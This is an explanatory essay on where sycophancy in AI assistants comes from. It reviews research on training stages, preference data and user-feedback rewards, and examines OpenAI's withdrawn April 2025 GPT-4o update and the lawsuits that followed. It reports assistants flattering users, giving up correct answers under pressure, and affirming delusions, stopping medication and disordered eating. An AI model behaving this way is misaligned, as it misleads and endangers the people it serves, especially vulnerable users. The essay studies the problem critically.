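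Internal documents are strongest as evidence on questions such as how many people a feature reached. In a federal trial that 29 states brought in August, lawyers confronted Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, with his public promotion of a "Take a Break" feature and an internal document showing that 1.8% of teenagers used it. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) gives the figure. This simple count shows, without any causal inference, that the feature reached very few of the people Meta said it would help.

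That trial ended in its second week, when Meta settled with nearly all the states for up to $18 billion while denying their allegations. Settlements have ended most of the other test cases too. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled in the second individual trial in Los Angeles, which had just begun. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. K.G.M.'s is therefore the only individual claim to reach a verdict so far. A settlement is weak evidence of causation, because a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial, an unpredictable jury or more documents being published.

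The agreement with the states could still produce better evidence. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta must offer young users a feed without personalized recommendations and give an independent auditor broad access to its information. Teenagers who choose that feed will differ from those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would give a misleading estimate of its effect. If Meta first offered the option to randomly chosen users, the auditor could estimate the effect of offering it. The announced terms let the auditor communicate directly with the attorneys general but do not mention access for outside researchers.

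## Which of these methods carry over to AI assistants

Blaming a harm on approval optimization requires showing the causal chain described in the first section, which runs from an approval signal, such as a thumbs-up, to the trained model, its responses, the user's behaviour and finally the harm. Most methods for studying feeds have a counterpart for assistants. So far these counterparts have produced fairly good evidence about how assistants respond and how people react, but conflicting evidence about where assistants' flattery comes from.

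### Where sycophancy could enter

A developer builds an assistant in stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text teaches a model to predict the next word and produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference training pushes it towards the answer marked as better out of two or more. Many developers add a stage of practice on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Approval signals usually enter at the preference stage, but sycophancy has other possible sources:

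- Human-written text contains plenty of deference, and so may the example conversations.
- Paid raters may favour agreeable answers. Training on their verdicts is approval optimization too, but if a company stopped using its users' thumbs-ups, the raters' taste would remain.
- The developer may train the model to be warm or supportive.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, may ask for the same tone.
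- A memory of earlier conversations may supply the model with the user's opinions.

Users also contribute to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages containing claims whose validity was known, so that agreeing with a user who was right would not count as sycophancy. The models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases where the message signalled little openness to disagreement and in 14.0% where it signalled a lot.

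These causes can also depend on one another. If a company asks for a warm tone because warm versions scored well with users, user approval has shaped the model through a manager's decision, even if the training data included no user ratings.

### A counterpart for each method

| Method for feeds | Counterpart for assistants | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Replaying fixed prompts to a model | How that model responds to a given message | Why it responds that way, and how often real users send such messages |
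| Browsing panels | Conversations that users donate | What people asked, what they read and what they asked next | What another model would have answered |
| Switching the feed | Assigning people to different versions of a model | The combined effect of everything that differs between the versions | Which difference mattered |
| Reordering the feed in the browser | A chatbot that researchers instruct to affirm or to challenge the user | Whether affirmation changes people | Why commercial assistants affirm |
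| Simulated platforms | Training experiments on open models | Whether a training signal can produce sycophancy | Whether it did so in a particular product |

Researchers could partly fill the gap in donated conversations by sending the donated messages to a second model, much as the counterfactual bots on YouTube reused real viewing histories. This works best for the first message, because later messages depend on the answers the user got, and the replayed conversation soon stops making sense.

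Replayed prompts are easy to run and easy to misread. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, showed why with multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability a model gave to each option, then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. The model's lead is the log-odds of its own answer over B before the suggestion, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model can switch to B only if

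push ≥ lead

Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on two models. The model with a lead of 1 in its original answer switches, and the model with a lead of 4 does not. Training after the base stage made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. A released assistant may therefore change its answers less often than its base model because it is more confident, even if it gives the user's opinion just as much weight. That confidence also makes its wrong answers harder for users to correct.

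The permitted length of the reply also matters. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model cannot finish its reasoning, giving in to a wrong objection and correcting a real mistake behave like results of a single tendency to change its answer. When the model has room to reason, the two behaviors become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Many tests of sycophancy, including Yao and colleagues' own, accept a single letter as the answer, but people don't use assistants that way.

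### What sycophantic answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, combined replayed prompts with experiments on people. They sent personal questions to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Among responses that took a clear position, they measured the share that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

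That headline figure is ambiguous. On the 3,027 general advice questions, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' reported rate was 48% higher. If this is a relative increase, the models' rate was about 58% (39 × 1.48). But the chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests percentage points and a rate of about 87% (39 + 48). The human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the preprint that they don't offer these answers as a standard for how a model should behave.

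Unwarranted affirmation is easier to identify in the other two sets of prompts. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the verdict on every post was that they were. The models still affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. In the other set, they affirmed 47% of statements describing acts such as deception or forging a signature.

The experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong, then read a reply that affirmed or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to affirm or criticize them. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic (affirming) and critical conditions on a seven-point scale.

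| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed these effects. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants in the critical condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

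These effects are large compared with those in the feed experiments, partly because participants received a verdict on one question and then answered that same question. The design also had no neutral condition, which creates a baseline problem like the one in the YouTube studies. In the live chat, the published 25% increase implies average ratings of about 4.2 after the critical chatbot and 5.2 after the sycophantic one. Without ratings from people who talked to nobody, we can't tell how much of that gap came from affirmation making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them humbler. The team tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between the two styles, because the sycophantic chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

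The study is therefore good evidence for the later steps of the chain, from responses to intentions, though not for lasting harm. It doesn't show whether approval training caused the sycophancy, because all 11 models were finished products and the team had no version of any of them without that training. It does show a motive for companies, since participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot in two of the experiments. A company that trained on such ratings would be rewarding sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, but they did not test it.

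### Which training stage is responsible

The usual explanation goes back to a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and co-authors, who found sycophancy in five assistants. They also examined comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two answers. According to the summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) But a year earlier, Ethan Perez and co-authors had found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

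The two findings may concern different behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released assistants, and found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But when a model had already answered and the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released versions gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those held most firmly.

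On this evidence, models start giving way sometime after pre-training, but not necessarily during preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only instruction tuning gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, giving way increased at each stage.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against the usual explanation that preference training causes sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After instruction tuning alone, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

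Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, working on one of the same models, OLMo 3. Their results look much less contradictory side by side:

| Test of OLMo 3 | Source | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer on mathematics or medicine | Yang and colleagues | 60.5% | 63.8% |
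| Agrees with the user's opinion | Yang and colleagues | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Protects the user's self-image in personal advice | Yang and colleagues | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Drops a correct multiple-choice answer | Blank and colleagues | 12% | 32% |

Preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic on every test, and OLMo 3 accounted for three of the four increases that Yang's team found. The teams also agree that Tülu 3 gave way slightly less often after preference training. They found increases of different sizes in OLMo 3, and differences between their tests probably explain much of the gap. Yang's team used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with invented justifications or citations, and the model already gave way most of the time before preference training. Blank's team used a single challenge and questions that all of its models had answered correctly, so there was more room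 for an increase.

Blank's team then retrained the model, which outsiders can't do with a platform's ranker. Much of OLMo 3's preference data paired answers from a large model and a very small one, with the large model's answer always marked as better. The large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 gave way 35% of the time when trained on these pairs with the original labels, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were swapped. Nothing else changed, so the labels caused the difference. Preference training on OLMo-style pairs also more than doubled the rate in Tülu 3, whose own preference data had slightly lowered it.

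The experiment is strong evidence about preference training but provides little evidence about the effects of human approval. No user or rater had judged those pairs. The model learned sycophancy from the contrast between two other models, and the team found no overt examples of it in the data. "Preference training" covers both this procedure and training on users' thumbs-ups, so attributing sycophancy to one does not by itself justify attributing it to the other.

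It also exposes a weakness in Yang's second argument, which is based on the amount of training data. The team measured how strongly each training example activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. Instruction data scored about as high as preference data on average, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. But preference training uses the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, so the data's average score is a poor guide to its effect. In all three models, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones.

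Neither team can trace the sycophancy to its original cause. Yang and colleagues point out that commercial models wrote much of the instruction data after going through preference training themselves. Human approval could have made an older assistant sycophantic, and the example conversations it wrote could then have passed the habit on. The large model that supplied the preferred answers for OLMo 3 raises a similar question.

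### Whether human approval rewards agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training on approval should increase sycophancy. In a simplified version of their model, *p* is the chance that the model agrees with a user's false claim before training, *a* is the reward for agreeing, *c* is the reward for correcting the user, and β is how hard training pushes towards reward. After training, the chance of agreeing is

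*p* e^(β*a*) / [*p* e^(β*a*) + (1 − *p*) e^(β*c*)]

Suppose *p* is 0.20 and β is 1. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the chance of agreeing rises to 0.40. If it earns one point less, the chance falls to 0.08. If *p* is 0, the chance stays at 0 whatever the rewards, so approval can amplify a tendency that earlier stages created but cannot create one.

To test whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, the team wrote prompts containing mistakes and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, which predict human judgments. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the team sampled several answers at a time and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

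An average over all prompts can hide this. If the rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40 on 35% of prompts and falls from 0.20 to 0.08 on the other 65%, the overall rate stays at about 0.20. A stage-by-stage comparison would show no effect of approval training, although sycophancy would have doubled for users who asked certain kinds of question. The even-sized rewards in this example are invented, and in the team's test the model with full RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

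People comparing AI answers have only a weak preference for those that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human comparisons. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The margin was 10.6 points among crowdworkers playing the part of users, 8.6 among visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a five-country project designed to record diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country project.

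Shapira's team suggests that one reason such results could differ is that people who wrote the question may share its mistaken assumption and reward an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater may not. If so, users' thumbs-ups would favor sycophantic answers more than paid raters' verdicts would. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, which is consistent with this explanation, but the collections differ in many other ways, and nobody trained a model on them to see what it would learn.

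### Varying user feedback alone

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one, then trained three versions of an assistant in the same way except for the weight on that prediction:

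| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Predicted Love | Change in Love reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

The last column comes from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions. Outsiders would like to see the same kind of experiment, which varies a single weight, run on a feed. The test shows that a user-approval signal can change a deployed assistant, most visibly by making its tone more positive and "bubbly". When pushed too far, the training produced repetitive affectionate sign-offs that attracted hearts, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

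However, a cheerful tone is not sycophancy, and none of the main outcomes measured whether the models agreed with false claims or bad plans. Giving Cheng's 2,000 Reddit posts to the three versions would be an easy way to test this, but only Meta has the models. Love reactions are also an unusual signal. Users gave them to only about 0.1% of messages, often in chats about bonding with the AI or at the end of a conversation, so the result may not apply to thumbs-ups on factual answers. Newer work, such as *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), predicts several user behaviours separately, which would let a developer reward some and penalize others, and could let researchers test them one at a time.

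### Tone and memory as rival causes

Experiments also support some of the rival causes. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer could therefore produce sycophancy by specifying a personality, without collecting any data on what users approve of.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. They had a language model write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model on the grades. They did not mention sycophancy in their request, but the instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user. Models trained for these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite qualities. The team had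 picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen qualities produced differences in both directions.

Memory can affect an assistant's answers after training is over. When the team placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the match between profile and user, not simply from the extra text. Because the profiles described invented people, the test measures the models' sensitivity to profiles and doesn't estimate what happens in ordinary use. Still, the same model could be more sycophantic to one person than to another, and an auditor who replays prompts through a fresh account would miss the difference.

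### What is easier and what is harder

Researchers have some advantages with AI assistants that they lack with feeds. They can send the same prompt to a model thousands of times, whereas a feed changes with every new post. Most of what an assistant writes comes from the model, so unless the assistant searches the web, researchers don't have to separate the algorithm's effects from those of angry columnists or partisan news sites. Nobody can rerun YouTube's 2016 recommender, but anyone with enough computing power can test or retrain an open model years after its release. The label-swapping experiment depended on that access.

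The lack of a neutral baseline is a bigger problem for assistants than for feeds. People can use a chronological feed, but a base model is not an assistant without the approval training. Base models often give malformed answers, which Yang and colleagues had to filter out, and one that Yao and colleagues tested stopped answering properly in the second turn. An instruction-tuned model is a better comparison, though the example conversations it was trained on may already reflect the effects of approval.

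Training an assistant also merges the signals it learns from. X can change its feed ranking by lowering the weight on replies, because that weight is separate from the model's predictions. In an assistant, thumbs-ups, raters' verdicts and example conversations all adjust the same parameters, and nobody can subtract one signal's effect afterwards. Testing a different mixture means training again, which in the Love experiment took Meta 256 high-end processors and one to two days per version. Filtering the training data may not help either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples from OLMo 3's preference data, with little effect on its sycophancy.

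Finally, conversations with an assistant are private. Researchers can collect public posts and the replies to them, but a harmful exchange with a chatbot usually becomes known only if the user, a relative or a court releases it, and the released exchanges are likely to be extreme. Donated conversations would give a better picture, but people may withhold the chats in which they were most vulnerable, which could make assistants look safer on average than they are.

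## A worked case: the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. The attempt to trace this sycophancy to the model's training is the most fully documented for any commercial assistant. OpenAI published two explanations, and journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers have since added to them. The evidence only partly supports critics, who often cite the episode as proof that training on users' approval makes assistants sycophantic.

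### From release to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. The company pre-trained a model, trained it on example responses, and then used reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring the model's answers. Staff tested many small changes separately and combined them into a single candidate, which then went through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test on a small number of users.

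The April candidate did well in most automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
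| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second, longer explanation |

Users had noticed almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including praise for a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted the user was a messenger from God. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and got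 them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

### What outsiders could establish

Outsiders could see without OpenAI's help that the behaviour became noticeable with one version and lessened when the company withdrew it. This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because any other cause would have to start and stop on the same days. A sudden change in what users wanted, for example, is unlikely to have followed that timing.

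Users' screenshots are much weaker evidence of how often the model behaved this way. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them received an absurd reply and posted it, there would have been 5,000 screenshots. People also began trying to provoke the model's flattery once it became a joke, which would have increased the number of examples even if the model stayed the same.

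Sending a fixed set of prompts many times before, during and after the update would have given a rate of sycophantic replies for each version. Outsiders can no longer test the updated version because OpenAI has withdrawn it. OpenAI removed most of the doubt about the update's effect by admitting that it had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", but it did not publish a rate.

### Several changes at once

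The rollback implicates the update as a whole, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and it withdrew them all together. Switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one makes it hard to isolate a cause for the same reason.

The system prompt is another possible cause. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Outsiders who compared the prompts suspected something similar. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* points to work by the writers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick on the wording change that may have been responsible.

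OpenAI's edit on Sunday night came before the rollback and apparently changed only the instructions. The company says it mitigated much of the problem. This shows that instructions could restrain the new model, but not that the original instructions had caused its behaviour. To test whether they had, OpenAI would have had to give the new model the old version's prompt.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, so the rollback compared a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one rather than with a neutral baseline. OpenAI described the March version as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the March version was one of those updates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries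 (2025), reports that the company kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

If OpenAI first rewarded its model for thumbs-ups in April, that reward cannot explain the March version's sycophancy. The second post suggests this timing when it says that the April update "introduced" an additional reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood it that way too. But the first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how the company teaches its models in general. If earlier versions had also learned from this feedback in some form, the March version was partly a product of approval optimization too. The posts don't make clear whether they had.

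### The company's explanation

Only OpenAI could say what it had changed in training. In its first post, published the day after the rollback began, it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In its second post, OpenAI wrote that the new reward used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

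OpenAI also believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs ratings have 0.3, the honest answer still leads by 0.1 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2). Now suppose the other changes act like a third signal that scores both answers equally but takes 0.3 of the weight from the primary signal. The flattering answer then leads by 0.2 (0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1). With the third signal but no thumbs data, the honest answer would lead by 0.7, so in this example the model becomes sycophantic only when OpenAI makes both changes.

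Later accounts are often less cautious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit", which was that training gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Georgetown Law states as fact that the system learned to favor answers that would please the customer immediately. Both accounts may be right, and the reporters had sources inside the company. But neither describes an experiment that separated the effect of the feedback reward from that of the other changes, and OpenAI has not published one.

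OpenAI's statement deserves some weight because it admitted fault and came from people who could see the training records. But OpenAI is an interested party, and an error in weighting several signals is less damaging to admit than a deliberate choice to keep people talking. Outsiders also depended on Facebook's account of its own data when they used its URLs dataset, but in that case another published dataset exposed the mistake. Georgetown's brief, which Laura Edelson of the Ad Observatory co-wrote, noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had released only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

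### Return visits and the decision to launch

The New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, covers both how OpenAI trained this version and how it chose it. Engineers made many candidates, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version called HH performed best. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post partly supports their account, because it lists "usage patterns" among the measures the company takes from A/B tests.

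If the employees are right, approval could have shaped ChatGPT even without a reward for thumbs-ups. Suppose OpenAI had trained five candidates without user feedback, and some flattered more than others. If people return more often to a flattering assistant, choosing the candidate with the highest return rate will tend to select a flattering one. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training, described earlier, worked in much the same way. A company that stopped training on thumbs-ups but still chose versions by return visits could therefore still end up with a flattering assistant.

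However, the A/B test does not show that flattery brought people back, because engineers had also tried to improve the candidates' science, coding and memory, any of which could make an assistant more useful. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), Stephanie Nguyen and her co-authors say companies would need to answer whether they have tested sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour and measured the effect on growth and retention.

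The Times's sources and OpenAI also differ about what staff knew before the launch. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem outside the formal tests. Dated messages from the channel would show what staff knew before the launch, and a court could order OpenAI to produce them.

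OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks return visits because it sees them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This is a reasonable defence of the measure in general, and the platforms make the same one for engagement-based ranking. It is less convincing for the April update, where OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts and that response turned out to be misleading.

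Pressure to increase use continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The message, which four employees described, is good evidence of the company's incentives that autumn, but it came six months too late to explain the April release. The complaints about GPT-5 also show that some of the demand for a warm, agreeable assistant comes from users.

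### What the lawsuits allege

The suspicion about engagement has become a formal accusation in lawsuits. The best-known case began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Seven other parties sued in November. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge then coordinated 13 cases, partly so they could share discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. By June 2026 the proceeding included at least 18 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

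One of the complaints, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and made it imitate empathy to keep a vulnerable man hooked. It cites OpenAI's April 2025 explanation as evidence. Florida, the first state to sue, quotes the same explanation and treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The explanation alone does not support the claim that the sycophancy was designed. In it, OpenAI admitted that the April version was sycophantic and that short-term feedback had contributed, but described the result as unintended.

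On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency, much as they had accused Meta of doing. As in New Mexico's cases against Meta, such a claim does not depend on what caused any one person's breakdown, so even a victory might leave the causal question open.

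OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, according to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributed the harm, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, to his "misuse" of the product. The claim about earlier risk factors raises the usual question of what would have happened to him without the software. Whether he broke the terms of use matters for legal responsibility but has little bearing on causation.

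The dates limit what the April admission can prove in such cases. The version that OpenAI described as noticeably more sycophantic was in use for only about four days. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died in April, so most or all of those conversations were with earlier versions. Alice Carrier, whose mother sued in June 2026, expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and July 2025, according to the complaint. Her mother would need evidence about how ChatGPT behaved throughout that period, which began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The admission is better evidence of what OpenAI knew from April 2025 onwards, which bears on negligence.

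These accusations have not been proven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, an October 2026 report on another family's suit, described the allegations in that case as unproven and contested. A federal suit against OpenAI was allowed to continue in April 2026, but a ruling of that kind does not decide what caused a death. The litigation may matter more for the documents it brings out. New York's attorney general has also demanded records on user engagement and on sycophancy specifically, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

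### Effects that may outlast the version

Withdrawing a model does not necessarily undo its effects on people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and report that for some people the effects lasted weeks or months. These cases cover a longer period than the April update. Someone the April version had convinced that they had a special mission could have kept believing it after the rollback, just as X users who turned off the algorithm still followed accounts it had shown them.

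Old conversations can also prolong the effect, because an assistant normally reads the earlier part of a conversation before it answers. A user who reopened an old chat after the rollback would have given the restored model the withdrawn model's flattery as context, and might have got more of it. Tests of whether the behaviour had receded should start in new conversations with memory switched off, then repeat the same prompts in old ones.

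The available figures on users' mental health don't show how those users would have fared without ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. That estimate came from conversations after GPT-5's release, and it doesn't show how many would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

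### The retraining test

OpenAI could measure the effect of the feedback reward by training the model again with and without it, keeping everything else fixed. Because the company suspects that the reward acted in combination with the update's other changes, it would need four versions: one with both, one with only the reward, one with only the other changes, and one with neither. Each would start from the same pre-trained model and run with the same system prompt. Graders who did not know which version they were reading would score the answers to prompts chosen in advance. Some prompts should contain mistakes or bad plans and others sound ones, so that graders could distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement.

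Suppose, with invented rates, that the four versions endorsed a user's mistake or bad plan this often:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feedback reward | 10% | 14% |
| With the feedback reward | 18% | 40% |

The full update raises the rate by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. The feedback reward alone adds 8 points and the other changes alone add 4, for a total of 12. The remaining 18 points (40 − 18 − 14 + 10) appear only when OpenAI combines the feedback reward with the other changes, so they can't be attributed to either alone.

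How much blame the feedback reward gets therefore depends on which models are compared. Adding it to the old recipe raises the rate by 8 points, while removing it from the finished update lowers the rate by 26. For the other changes, the figures are 4 and 22. The two removals add up to 48 points, although the whole increase was 30. Averaging each pair gives 17 points to the feedback reward and 13 to the rest, which add up to 30, but the average is an accounting convention and does not describe any model that OpenAI could train.

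Each figure is still useful for a practical decision. An engineer repairing the update needs the figure of 26, because removing the feedback reward would eliminate most of the increase. Another company deciding whether to add thumbs-up data to a model like the old one should use the figure of 8. A critic who says the reward was responsible for the sycophancy and a defender who says it was nearly harmless by itself could both be describing this table correctly.

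The real test would be larger, because "the other changes" included at least memory and fresher data, and testing every combination of even three changes would take eight versions. OpenAI would also have to train each version more than once, since two runs with the same recipe can give different results. The test would cover only the training reward. To find out whether choosing versions by return visits also favours flattery, OpenAI would need to compare how sycophantic its released and rejected candidates were.

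Some of this evidence may already exist. OpenAI says it tests changes independently before combining them, and that each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own. It may therefore have kept models close to the two single-change versions in the table, and if so, it could run the preset prompts on them without training new models.
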